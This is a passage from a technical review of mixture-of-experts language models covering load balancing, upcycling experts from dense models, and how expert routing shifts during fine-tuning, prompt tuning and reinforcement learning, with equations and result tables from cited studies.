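One reply to *Ban&Pick* is that a model without balancing wastes far more. In OLMoE's ablation, the unbalanced model left most first-layer experts almost unused and fell behind the balanced model within a few billion tokens. In Hou and Yurtsever's unbalanced models with 64 experts, between 16% and 24% of the experts received less than 1% of an even share, and about half received less than a quarter of one.

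Yet those models' perplexity was within 0.02 of that of the models with a balancing loss. When Hou and Yurtsever varied the loss coefficient, perplexity was lowest at 0.0001, a hundredth of the usual value, with 16% of experts still practically unused. These runs lasted only about 1.1 billion tokens, less than OLMoE's ablation needed to show a clear difference, and a model may not need all its experts so early. The runs don't show whether starting with weak balancing and strengthening it once the experts differ would work better than a constant coefficient. The Qwen team's switch to a tighter constraint suggests that stronger balancing could undo much of the specialization that weak balancing had allowed.

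## Experts copied from a dense model

The models discussed so far started from random weights, so their experts differed from the first step. Developers who already have a trained dense model can instead copy its feed-forward layers to make the experts, a shortcut called sparse upcycling. The copies start out identical, so the router's choice among them makes no difference at first. The experts seem to stay somewhat similar through many billions of tokens of further training.

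Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced this method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). They replaced about half of the feed-forward layers in trained T5 language models and vision transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Each new layer had 32 copies of the original feed-forward network and a router with random weights. They carried over everything else, including attention, unchanged, then continued training. After extra training that used about 60% of the compute already spent on the dense T5-Base model, the upcycled version reached 69.8% token accuracy on the pretraining task, compared with 68.3% for the dense model given the same extra compute.

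### Why identical experts teach the router nothing

Let $F$ be the dense feed-forward network. At the start, every expert computes the same function, so $E_i(x) = F(x)$. Suppose the layer rescales the chosen experts' gate weights to sum to one, and call the rescaled weights $\tilde p_i$. The output is then

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde p_i\, E_i(x) = \Big(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde p_i\Big) F(x) = F(x)$$

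The chosen set $\mathcal{T}$ and the weights have dropped out. The router could send the token to any $k$ experts in any proportions, and the model would make the same prediction. The gradient of the prediction loss confirms this. For a chosen expert it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \tilde p_i\,\big(g \cdot E_i(x) - g \cdot y\big) = 0$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. A router normally learns from the difference between what one expert contributes and what the whole layer contributes, and here that difference is zero for every token. Only the load-balancing loss and the z-loss can move the router's weights at this point (apart from weight decay), and neither depends on what the experts compute.

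Many models, including OLMoE, don't rescale the gate weights. The chosen weights then sum to some $s$ below one, and the layer outputs a shrunken copy of the dense result:

$$y = s\,F(x), \qquad s = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \big(g \cdot F(x)\big)\, p_j \times \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } j \in \mathcal{T} \\ -s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The router now gets a gradient, but it only reflects how large the output should be. In the four-expert toy layer from the first section, $s$ is 0.88. If a larger output would lower the loss, the update raises the scores of experts 2 and 4, in proportion to 0.077 and 0.028, and lowers those of experts 1 and 3 by the same total, even though all four experts would have produced the same output. A larger output probably helps at first, because the rest of the model learned to work with the full-sized $F(x)$.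 If so, early training makes the router more confident in choices it made at random.

With two experts per token and nearly equal scores, $s$ is about 1/4 for a layer of eight experts and 1/16 for a layer of 32. Rescaling avoids this shrinkage, and Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that it helped their vision models but not their language models. After a million steps, the language models' accuracy on the pretraining task was 70.7% with rescaling and 70.8% without, and their average score on the SuperGLUE language benchmark was 78.8% with rescaling and 79.3% without. Exactly reproducing the dense model at the first step therefore seems to matter little in the long run, at least for language.

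### How the copies come apart

A router with random weights still divides the tokens among the experts. Each expert gets gradients only from the tokens it processed, so the copies differ slightly after one update. The router computes its scores from the hidden state, so similar tokens tend to go to the same expert. The experts' shares therefore differ in content from the start, and their updates differ by more than the sampling noise that random assignment would produce.

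In an invented example, a layer has two experts and receives two equally common kinds of token, A and B. The layer should output 1 for A and −1 for B, but the dense network learned to output 0 for both, which is the best single output. The random router sends 60% of the A tokens and 40% of the B tokens to expert 1, and the rest to expert 2. The best single output is now 0.2 for expert 1 and −0.2 for expert 2. If both experts learn these outputs and the loss is half the squared error, the loss on an A token is 0.32 at expert 1 and 0.72 at expert 2. The router can then lower the loss by sending more A tokens to expert 1, which moves the experts' outputs further apart.

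How far apart the experts move depends on how uneven the first split is. With a 52/48 split, the experts would only reach 0.04 and −0.04, and the difference in loss would be 0.08 instead of 0.40. With an exactly even split, neither expert would move.

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves a version of the router's half of this process, for a simplified model that learns to imitate a teacher. Once the experts differ in a way that relates to the teacher's own division of the inputs, a router with no preferences becomes unstable. A small preference in a useful direction then grows at each step by a factor of about

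$$1 + \frac{\eta \lambda}{\tau}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the softmax temperature and $\lambda$ is a number that is positive once the experts differ in this way.

This kind of growth would explain why adding noise to the copies might achieve little. If differences between the copies grow by 1% per step, making them ten times larger at the start saves only about 230 steps out of the hundreds of thousands in an upcycling run. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in the expert weights had little or no effect, while large amounts hurt performance. Adding noise to the router's weights did not help either.

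But the same reasoning implies that plain copies should soon catch up with experts that started out different. Longer runs suggest that they don't.

### Upcycling compared with training from scratch

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models from random weights. The language models trained this way caught up with the upcycled ones once both had used about 120% of the dense model's compute. The researchers attribute the faster progress from scratch partly to a higher learning rate and partly to the experts' ability to develop independently from the beginning.

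In a separate test on vision models, the researchers kept the rest of the trained network but gave the experts random weights. These experts caught up with the copied ones only after long training. Mixing copied and random experts in the same layer also did worse than copying all of them.

Muennighoff and colleagues found a much earlier crossover when they tested upcycling for OLMoE. They took OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and made eight experts from each feed-forward layer, with two used per token. They then trained this model and an equivalent one with random starting weights for 610 billion tokens each. The model trained from scratch caught up at about 500 billion tokens and began to lead at about 600 billion. Both runs ended soon afterward, so the evidence that upcycling's advantage had disappeared is stronger than the evidence that training from scratch would have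 stayed ahead.

The crossover came after 25% of the tokens the dense model had seen. The share of compute was somewhat higher, because each token passes through two full-sized experts instead of one feed-forward network, but still far below 120%. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that their models used a different architecture and routing method. They also suspect that a small model trained on 2 trillion tokens has weights so well suited to a dense network that they leave little room for exploration. Upcycling would also have forced OLMoE to keep some of the dense model's settings, including an initialization method that made training less stable. They planned to train on 5 trillion tokens, so they started from random weights.

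Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) show in *Drop-Upcycling* that the crossover can also come later than in OLMoE's test. They trained dense models on 1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code, converted them in several ways, and trained the converted models on another 500 billion tokens. Each layer had eight experts and used two per token. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| How the experts start | 0.4 billion total parameters | 8.9 billion total parameters |
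|---|---|---|
| Random, like the rest of the model | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the neurons redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Random, with the rest of the model copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

At both sizes, the model trained from scratch was still behind plain upcycling after training on half as many tokens as the dense model had. The comparison does not count the trillion tokens used to train the dense model, so it applies to developers who already have one.

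The most surprising result is in the last row, where the experts started from random weights and only attention, the embeddings and the other shared parts came from the dense model. This method still beat using exact copies for the experts at both model sizes. In the larger model, reusing everything except the experts raised the score from 34.5 to 38.9, and copying the experts as well lowered it to 37.4. Most of upcycling's benefit therefore seems to come from the parts outside the experts, at least over 500 billion tokens. This fits Komatsuzaki and colleagues' vision test, in which random experts were worse at first and caught up later.

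All these mixture-of-experts runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so a higher learning rate cannot explain why plain copies did worse than random experts.

### Weak specialization in Mixtral

Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B is the best-known model that may have started from copied experts. Like Nakamura and colleagues' models, it has eight experts per layer and uses two per token, so an even spread would send 25% of a domain's tokens to each expert. Muennighoff and colleagues found shares close to 25% in every layer they examined, both for specialized text such as scientific papers and for general web pages. Mixtral's experts also specialized less by vocabulary entry than OLMoE's.

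They suggest that this happened because Mistral AI built Mixtral from its dense model Mistral. Outside researchers inferred this origin. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Tianle Cai, "Mixtral from Mistral", for it, and elsewhere write only that Mixtral "reportedly" used upcycling.

Weak domain specialization by itself is poor evidence of copying. OpenMoE started from random weights and also spread domains almost evenly across its experts, and balancing within small batches can have the same effect. The weak preference for vocabulary entries is better evidence, since OpenMoE routed by token identity rather than domain. But Mixtral's training data and balancing method are not public, so several explanations remain possible.

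Nakamura and colleagues' controlled runs support the suggestion better than Mixtral does. Their models had eight experts, used two per token and balanced the load separately in each layer. When the experts started as exact copies, routing was nearly uniform across domains in all layers but the last. Models of the same design trained from scratch sent Japanese text, English text and code to different experts. Starting from copies can therefore prevent domain specialization, even though having few, large experts does not.

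### Redrawing part of each expert

Drop-Upcycling, which has the table's best scores, makes the copies very different at the start while keeping part of what the dense network learned. For each expert separately, it randomly picks a fraction $r$ of the neurons and redraws all their weights from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the old weights. It leaves the other neurons unchanged. With $r = 0.5$, two experts share about a quarter of their neurons, and the expected cosine similarity between their weights is also about $(1 - r)^2 = 0.25$.

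Nakamura and colleagues tried six values of $r$, the fraction of neurons redrawn, on runs of up to 150 billion tokens. Redrawing 10% or 25% of the neurons looked promising at first, but redrawing half eventually did better. Redrawing 75% or all of them discarded too much. This is evidence against the idea that copied experts need only a small change to separate, because even at $r = 0.1$ they differ in about a fifth of their neurons. A better explanation, which both Nakamura and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues favor, is that the copies start in the same local optimum and have difficulty leaving it.

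The domain plots are consistent with the scores. With $r = 0.5$, different experts handled Japanese, English and code in many layers, much as in models trained from scratch. This held under both balancing methods.

When the experts were exact copies, the routing depended heavily on the balancing method. The main runs used a balancing loss that pools the counts from all layers, so a single layer can be very uneven as long as different layers send most of their tokens to different experts. Under this loss, the router settled on two experts in each layer and left most of the others with few tokens or none. Applying a loss to each layer separately prevented this collapse and gave the nearly uniform routing described above. But over the first 40 billion tokens, the training loss was about the same with either method.

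If the experts had learned different things, we would expect predictions to get worse when routing collapsed onto two of them. The similar losses suggest that the other six added very little by then. The symmetry argument leads us to expect this at the first step, but it is surprising after 40 billion tokens.

The collapse also makes the table harder to interpret. A layer that always uses the same two experts is in effect a dense layer of twice the width, so the exact copies in the main runs could hardly benefit from having eight experts. Balancing each layer separately made no difference within 40 billion tokens, but it might have made one over 500 billion. Some of Drop-Upcycling's advantage may therefore come from avoiding collapse. Repeating the full-length comparison with each layer balanced separately would show how much.

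Whether noise helps is also unsettled. Adding it to half the weights raised Nakamura and colleagues' scores by 0.7 and 1.7 points. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced a random half of the individual weights with new values, but the model without this change was still slightly ahead after 700 billion tokens. One possible reason is that replacing half the individual weights damages every neuron, whereas Drop-Upcycling leaves half the neurons unchanged. The experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of replacement in otherwise identical runs.

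*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) still replaces individual weights, redrawing each weight of its routed experts with a probability of 55%, but it also keeps an unchanged copy of the dense network as a shared expert. The damage to the routed experts probably matters less in this design because every token still passes through the intact copy.

### Differences taken from the dense weights

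Random changes make experts differ in ways unrelated to what the dense network has learned. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives the differences from the dense weights instead. It uses singular value decomposition to write the dense feed-forward network's output matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. It then divides the pieces into blocks and builds each expert's output matrix from one block, scaled down to a thousandth of the original matrix's magnitude. A shared expert holds a full copy of the dense network, so the layer starts as the dense network plus small corrections that differ between blocks.

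They tested the method on speech translation, with 6,900 hours of training speech and a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters. Expert difference is one minus the average cosine similarity between the experts' output matrices before training. Output change is the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions, which is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. BLEU measures translation quality.

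| Starting point | Expert difference | Output change | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, fine-tuned | – | 0 | 19.66 |
| Exact copies | 0.01% | 1.64 | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 2% | 1.64 | 18.36 |
| Partly redrawn copies | 99.99% | 4.93 | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 88.02% | 0.12 | 22.24 |

The 88% difference is about what one would expect from how the experts were built. Matrices built from different blocks are exactly perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The eight experts form four pairs that each share a block, so the two experts are nearly identical in 4 of the 28 possible pairings. This would give an average difference of about 86%. A small random change to each expert accounts for the rest.

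SPRI's lead over the other conversions is large, but some of it may come from the size of the output rather than from the decomposition. Exact copies with rescaled gate weights should reproduce the dense model exactly, but their output change in the table is 1.64, probably because every method received the same shared expert. The routed copies contribute $F(x)$ and the shared expert adds another $F(x)$, so the layer outputs $2F(x)$. SPRI avoids this doubling because its routed experts start out so small.

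The other problem is that this version of Drop-Upcycling does not match the setting that worked best for Nakamura and colleagues. Redrawing half the neurons should give a difference of about 75%. A difference of 99.99% implies that nearly all of them were redrawn or that the new weights were much larger than the old ones.

Shan and colleagues conclude from the table that more diverse experts generally translate better. But in another test, they kept SPRI's training schedule and changed only the experts' initial output matrices. Exact copies scored 19.64, noisy copies 19.59 and partly redrawn copies 18.94, so quality fell as the differences grew. SPRI's own matrices scored 22.24. How the experts differ seems to matter more than how much they differ, at least when training data is scarce. The study does not measure routing, so it does not show whether these experts came to handle different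 languages.

### Experts from several models, and several routers

Copying from more than one dense model also breaks the symmetry. Nakamura and colleagues tested one such method, Branch-Train-Mix. They trained three copies of the dense model for another 100 billion tokens each, one on Japanese, one on English and one on code. They made two experts from each of these models and two from the original, and averaged the four models' remaining weights. The larger resulting model scored 38.6, better than exact copies (37.4) but worse than Drop-Upcycling (40.3), despite the 300 billion extra tokens. It gained its advantage over exact copies early in training, then improved about as slowly as they did.

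Starting with experts that specialize in different domains therefore does not guarantee good progress. Each expert in this setup also had an identical copy, so the router still had nothing to learn about choosing between the two. Averaging the attention weights of four models may also have done some harm.

*DivMoE* (2026) also combines experts from different domains, but splits the feed-forward networks into smaller experts. With plain upcycling, more than 60% of tokens at layer 36 went to two experts. Domain-specific starting weights spread the tokens more widely, and an added constraint evened out the load between groups of experts while preserving specialization within each group.

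The same paper reports that small experts cut from a single dense model have near-chance accuracy on downstream tasks, however the network is divided. One possible reason is that the symmetry argument guarantees the dense output only if each expert is a complete copy. Suppose $F(x) = A(x) + B(x)$, and a layer holds two copies of $A$ and two of $B$. A token that goes to both copies of $A$ gets nothing from $B$. In such a layer, the choice of experts matters from the first step, while the router is still random.

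*Router Upcycling* (2025) replaces the usual single router with a mixture of several. With plain upcycling, the eight experts' average routing weights for code in the last layer ranged only from 0.109 to 0.135, close to an even share of 0.125. With several routers, expert 4 received a weight of 0.282 on mathematics and 0.039 on Wikipedia. Its use therefore depends on the domain, but uneven weights do not show that the experts compute different functions.

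### Whether routing settles early in upcycled models

None of these papers tracks how far the copies diverge from one checkpoint to the next, or reports router saturation for an upcycled model. Shan and colleagues compared the experts' weights only before training. Nakamura and colleagues have released checkpoints and training logs, but they do not specify whether these include intermediate checkpoints. None of the papers describes a set of checkpoints as extensive as OLMoE's 244, so it is an open question whether routing in upcycled models settles early.

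The router learns little until the experts differ, so useful assignments might form later than in a model trained from scratch. But the hidden states come from a trained network and should change slowly at first, and the router gets almost no gradient from the prediction loss, so its random first assignments might persist. In Jha and colleagues' models, the untrained router's choices had left no trace by step 200, but in an upcycled model they could last much longer.

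In OLMoE, high saturation at an early checkpoint shows that the router had already learned much of its final assignment. In an upcycled model, it could also mean that the router had learned almost nothing and changed little afterward. Comparing the router at each checkpoint with both the untrained router and the final one would separate these cases. Measuring the similarity between experts at the same checkpoints would show whether routing reorganizes once the copies diverge.

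## Routing during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. If routing has locked in by the end of pretraining, most assignments should stay the same through these stages. Measurements of expert load suggest that most do, but in a direct count of one model's assignments, about half had changed.

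### Load after fine-tuning

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on about 608,000 examples of instructions, code and mathematics, without the load-balancing loss. The model's score on the GSM8K math problems rose from 3.0 to 40.5, but the balancing loss, which they still measured on the tuning data, only fell from 12.22 to 12.16.

These values fit a common variant of the loss that counts all eight of a token's experts, so that even routing scores 8 and the worst case is 64. They are too high for the scale used in the first section, where the loss can't exceed 8 when each token goes to 8 of 64 experts. Both before and after fine-tuning, they were about 1.5 times the value for even routing.

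Fine-tuning evidently didn't make the load less even. This is weak evidence that tokens kept going to the same experts, because the load-balancing loss doesn't depend on which expert carries which load. If experts 5 and 9 exchanged all their tokens, this loss wouldn't change.

The evidence from OpenMoE has a similar weakness. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 58,000 chat conversations, and the experts chosen for tokens late in a passage still tended to be full. Experts accept tokens in order of arrival until they are full, so any uneven load will mostly affect late tokens. The pattern could therefore persist even if fine-tuning changed which experts were overloaded.

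### Assignments after fine-tuning

In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared expert assignments before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, which chooses six of 64 experts per token and also has two shared experts, on either 20,000 math examples or 20,000 coding examples, repeated five times, for 782 weight updates. They then ran about 5,000 held-out tokens of the same kind through the original and tuned models and measured the overlap between the two sets of experts chosen for each token. This overlap is router saturation with the original model as the reference. They also measured the total variation distance between the two models' expert loads.

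| Fine-tuning method | Experts kept, math | Experts kept, coding | Load distance, math | Load distance, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 46.9% | 48.2% | 0.320 | 0.315 |
| Load-balancing loss added | 42.0% | 39.1% | 0.306 | 0.317 |
| Router scores pulled toward the original | 48.5% | 48.1% | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| Router weights held near the original | 48.0% | 48.6% | 0.312 | 0.321 |

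Whichever method Lee and colleagues used, the average token kept fewer than three of its six experts after Moonlight's fine-tuning, which covered less than a billion tokens. About 9% of experts would match by chance if the load were even. In OLMoE's most settled layers, about 60% of the experts chosen at the first checkpoint were still chosen five trillion tokens later. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and Lee and colleagues averaged over all layers, but routing that had persisted through most of pretraining would not necessarily persist through this fine-tuning.

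On coding, adding the balancing loss changed the load slightly less than pulling the scores toward the original ones did, but it replaced many more experts. One could not have told from the load distances which method disturbed the assignments most.

The last row helps to locate the cause. In those runs, a penalty kept each layer's router matrix $W_\ell$ near its original value:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda \,\operatorname{mean}_{\ell}\, \lVert W_\ell - W_\ell^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2$$

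where $L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ was 10,000. If every router matrix had moved by a distance of just 0.01, the penalty would have been 1, which is large next to a language model's prediction loss. The matrices therefore probably hardly moved, but tokens changed experts about as often as in unrestricted fine-tuning. Most of the changes must then have come from the hidden states that the router reads, or from Moonlight's balancing offsets. The offsets are the less likely cause, because Lee and colleagues stopped updating them in the runs that pulled the router's scores, and the overlap was much the same there.

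He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, also found substantial drift, measured as the KL divergence between the router's probabilities before and after tuning. The divergence was large for ordinary fine-tuning and for DenseMixer, which also sends gradients to the router scores of unselected experts. It was small for their own method, ExpertCondenser, which changed the layers' outputs more than the others did. They conclude that it adapts the experts and leaves the routing mostly intact.

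That conclusion may be too strong. ExpertCondenser runs two experts for every token and chooses the rest using trainable offsets, but the gate weights still come from the router's unadjusted scores. If the divergence is also computed from the unadjusted scores, it does not measure changes in assignment caused by the offsets or by the two experts that always run. Counting the chosen experts, as Lee and colleagues did, would show whether the assignments changed.

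### Rerouting without changing any weights

Because the router selects experts based on the hidden state, changing the prompt can send the same text to different experts. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With all the models' weights frozen, they used three methods to adapt the models to the task of labeling abusive online comments. GEPA rewrites the instruction in ordinary language, prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning gives learned vectors to the attention in every layer.

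Expert load was compared on the comment's own tokens, which were identical in every version. On Qwen3, GEPA's rewritten instruction shifted only 3 to 4% of the load at any depth. Across the two models, prompt tuning and prefix tuning shifted two to four times as much as GEPA on average.

For Qwen3 with 500 learned vectors, they also compared individual assignments. All the figures below describe the same tokens, averaged over layers.

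| Compared with the original prompt | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each token's eight experts replaced | 21% | 22% |
| Tokens with a different top expert | 37% | 40% |
| Tokens with at least one expert replaced | 87% | 90% |

Routing under prompt tuning could be called 79% or 13% stable, depending on the table row. If the eight experts were replaced independently of one another, the gap would be about the same.

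Most of this rerouting seems to be a side effect of the adaptation. Aleksandrov and colleagues recorded the experts and gate weights that the adapted models used on the user's message, then forced the unadapted model to use them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unadapted model scored 0.459, the prompt-tuned one 0.832 and the prefix-tuned one 0.807. Using the adapted models' routes closed none of the gap for prompt tuning and 0.034 of it for prefix tuning. Forcing the original routes on the adapted models lowered their scores by 0.014 and 0.023, while replacing the same number of experts at random lowered them by 0.015 and 0.010.

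Deliberately changing the routing can have a much larger effect. Training only Qwen3's routers, which hold 12.6 million weights, raised the unadapted model's score from 0.461 to 0.800. This moved 8% of the load on the comment tokens, less than prompt or prefix tuning typically did. The two experiments aren't fully comparable because the trained routers also acted while the model wrote its answer, whereas the borrowed routes applied only to the user's message. Still, the amount of rerouting doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters.

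### Router weights in an audio model

In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that reinforcement learning works by changing the routing. They trained Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct to reason step by step about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. For each part of the model, they then divided the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights.

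In the first of two training stages, the router's relative change grew from about 0.0003 in layer 0 to 0.0018 in layer 45, while the experts' shrank from about 0.0011 to 0.0006. The experts therefore changed nearly four times as much as the router in layer 0, but only a third as much in layer 45. The second stage produced the same pattern. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to send tokens to different experts, and that the experts already contained the necessary knowledge.

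Nobody counted how many tokens changed experts. The largest change in the router's weights was under 0.2%, which would mostly affect tokens whose expert scores were nearly tied, unless the change happened to align with the hidden states. The hidden states changed much more. For the same input, the cosine distance between the states before and after the first stage was about 0.040 at layer 40 and 0.061 at layer 47, or angles of about 16 and 20 degrees. If many tokens did change experts, the change in hidden states was probably a larger cause than the change in the router's weights, as in Moonlight.

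Many experts in the late layers hardly changed, perhaps because few training tokens reached them, which is a simpler explanation for their low average. Putting the original routers back into the trained model would directly test whether the new reasoning ability depends on changes to the routers. If it does, the ability should mostly disappear.

### Why small changes matter in reinforcement learning

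Large reinforcement-learning systems usually use two separate programs. One generates answers quickly and the other computes the weight updates. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, describe three reasons why the two can disagree about a token's experts:

- The programs round numbers differently, so their router scores differ slightly even with identical weights.
- The system often splits a large batch of answers into several updates, so the later updates train on answers from a slightly older model.
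- In asynchronous training, generation continues while the weights are changing, which makes the answers older still.

A tiny rounding difference changes a dense network's output only slightly, but in a mixture-of-experts layer it can replace one expert's output with another's. If the two experts closest to a token's last slot score 1.000 and 0.999, an error of 0.002 is enough to switch them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 routed layers, so an answer of 1,000 tokens involves 48,000 selections. If rounding changed one selection in a thousand, 48 would differ between the two programs.

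These differences change the probability that the training program assigns to each token of the answer, and the training method needs that probability to calculate how much to adjust the model. They also cause training to update experts that did not help produce the answer. Comparing probabilities can't always detect this second problem, because if two experts compute the same output for a token, switching between them changes which expert is trained without changing any probability.

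### Replaying routes and discarding answers

A common correction, truncated importance sampling, weights each token by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability during generation, up to a limit. This partly corrects for answers that the current model would be less likely to give, but doesn't restore the experts used during generation.

Rollout routing replay records which experts processed each token during generation and makes the training program use the same ones. According to *Router Drift Control*, however, replay biases the gradient. If the current router would choose expert 9 but replay uses expert 5, expert 9 gets no update from that token, even though the current model would use it. On the other hand, expert 5 did help produce the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether replaying the old routing or using the current routing does less harm.

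Their alternative keeps the current routing and discards the answers for which the two programs disagree most. For an answer $y$, let $u_l^{\mathrm{gen}}(e)$ be the share of expert selections in layer $l$ that went to expert $e$ during generation, and $u_l^{\mathrm{train}}(e)$ the same share in the training program. With $L$ routed layers, the drift score is

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{e} \left| u_l^{\mathrm{gen}}(e) - u_l^{\mathrm{train}}(e) \right|$$

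Suppose a layer has four experts and an answer involves 20 selections. If the counts are 8, 6, 4 and 2 during generation and 7, 6, 4 and 3 in training, the layer adds 0.05 to the answer's score. Before every update, the method ranks answers of similar length by this score and drops the 8% with the highest scores.

The score compares expert loads, so like OLMoE's balancing loss, it can't detect routing changes that leave the loads the same. If one token moves from expert 3 to expert 9 and another moves from 9 to 3, the changes cancel and the score is zero. Comparing the experts token by token would detect these changes, and the system already records which experts each token uses.

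Jin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table gives each version's best score with one update per batch of 2,048. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and the other three tests cover math.

| | ZebraLogic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
| With routing replay | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 | 97.6 |
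| With importance sampling | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 98.2 |
| With importance sampling and drift filtering | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 97.8 |

Here replay helped little, and the logic puzzles were the only tasks where filtering clearly beat importance sampling. Corrections mattered more when the answers were older. With four updates per batch instead of one, plain GRPO fell to 46.3 on ZebraLogic and 50.8 on AIME 2025, while replay kept the ZebraLogic score at 55.2. In fully asynchronous training, filtering with importance sampling averaged 5.5 points higher on the two AIME tests than importance sampling alone, and 4.5 points higher than replay.

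The 5.5 points are reasonable evidence for filtering, although taking each run's best score can favor a method whose scores fluctuate more. The 4.5-point lead over replay is harder to interpret because some of it may come from importance sampling, which the filtered runs used and the replay runs did not. A fair comparison would use importance sampling in the replay runs too.

### Leaving the router free, anchoring it or freezing it

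Lee and colleagues provide the fullest comparison for supervised fine-tuning. Their main method anchors the router by adding a bias to its scores during training. For each training example, they average the original router's probabilities over the question, and separately over the answer. If $\pi_e$ is that average for expert $e$, limited to a moderate range, the adjusted score is

$$z'_e = z_e + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_e - \operatorname{mean}_{j} \log \pi_{j}\big)$$

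With four experts whose averages are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\beta = 1$, the bias is about 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. The router can still choose different experts for each token, but it tends to choose those the original model used for that passage. The researchers remove the bias after training. Scores in the table are averages over nine benchmarks. The larger math set has about 94,000 examples.

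| | Moonlight, math | Moonlight, coding | Moonlight, larger math set | Qwen3-30B, math | Qwen3-30B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free router | 20.25 | 33.34 | 40.44 | 56.96 | 64.10 |
| Anchored by score bias | 28.27 | 39.59 | 41.40 | 57.58 | 63.13 |
| Anchored by weight penalty | 27.69 | 39.35 | – | 57.39 | 63.93 |
| Load-balancing loss | 20.61 | 33.95 | 31.20 | 54.94 | 62.97 |

Anchoring raised Moonlight's scores by six to eight points on the two small datasets, but by only one point on the larger math set. On Qwen3, it made no clear difference for math, and the free router was slightly better for coding. Anchoring may therefore be most useful for certain models when they have little data, though Lee and colleagues could not identify what makes a model benefit.

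It is also unclear why anchoring works. On coding, the anchored and free versions of Moonlight kept almost the same share of their experts, 48.1% and 48.2%, yet their scores differed by more than six points, so preserving assignments can't explain the gap. The bias also doesn't need to favor the right experts. Lee and colleagues grouped experts that often ran together, then shuffled the bias within each group. This changed 46 to 60% of the experts it favored most, but the average score fell by only about one point.

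The researchers treat the preservation of these groups as a by-product of anchoring, not the reason it helps. After math training, the groups in anchored models resembled the original ones more closely than those in free models did, with a similarity of 0.63 against 0.58. But the most damaging control, which shuffled the bias across all experts and let it alone decide the selection, had the highest group similarity, at 0.64, and scored only 3.59 on the benchmarks. This result is also a reason not to rely on a single similarity score to judge whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's routing.

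None of these runs froze the router. In the version that Lee and colleagues call "hard", the unshuffled prior determined the experts during training. This version scored 24.08 on math and 31.54 on coding, well below the soft version. But it used one set of experts for every token in a question and one set for every token in an answer, while a frozen router still selects experts separately for each token, so the result is weak evidence about freezing. The weight penalty is much closer to freezing the router, and it did about as well as the score bias.

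Freezing is still common. Unsloth, a fine-tuning toolkit, disables router training by default, and the developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze the router for reinforcement learning. Freezing prevents updates from damaging the router's weights, but the Moonlight results suggest that many assignments could still change. In reinforcement learning, it also doesn't remove rounding differences, and hidden states can still drift between generation and training. Of these methods, only replay keeps the choice of experts fixed for a given answer.

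The case against restoring the balancing loss is somewhat stronger. Moonlight scored nine points lower on the larger math set with the loss than with a free router. In He, Ding and colleagues' experiments, removing the loss raised the average math score from 65.3 to 70.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 56.4 to 59.0 for Qwen1.5-MoE. On Moonlight's two small datasets, however, the model did no worse with the loss than with a free router.

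### Layers, learning rates and unfamiliar data

OLMoE's steady balancing loss is compatible with Moonlight's changed assignments, because the loss measures how evenly tokens are spread across experts, not which experts each token is sent to. Half of OLMoE's assignments could also have changed. Whether they did probably depends on the layer, the learning rate and how much the new data differs from the old.

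Late layers usually settle first during pretraining, but they may not be the most stable afterward. In OLMoE, late routing follows the token that the model is about to predict, and post-training changes those predictions. Consistent with this, the audio model's router weights changed most in late layers, and prefix tuning in gpt-oss moved 23–28% of the load in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 10–15% in the first. The late layers in gpt-oss shifted toward the experts that the original model uses when it writes its own text. But in Qwen3, prompt and prefix tuning moved the load most in early layers, 11–17% compared with 5–8% in the last quarter, so the pattern isn't general.

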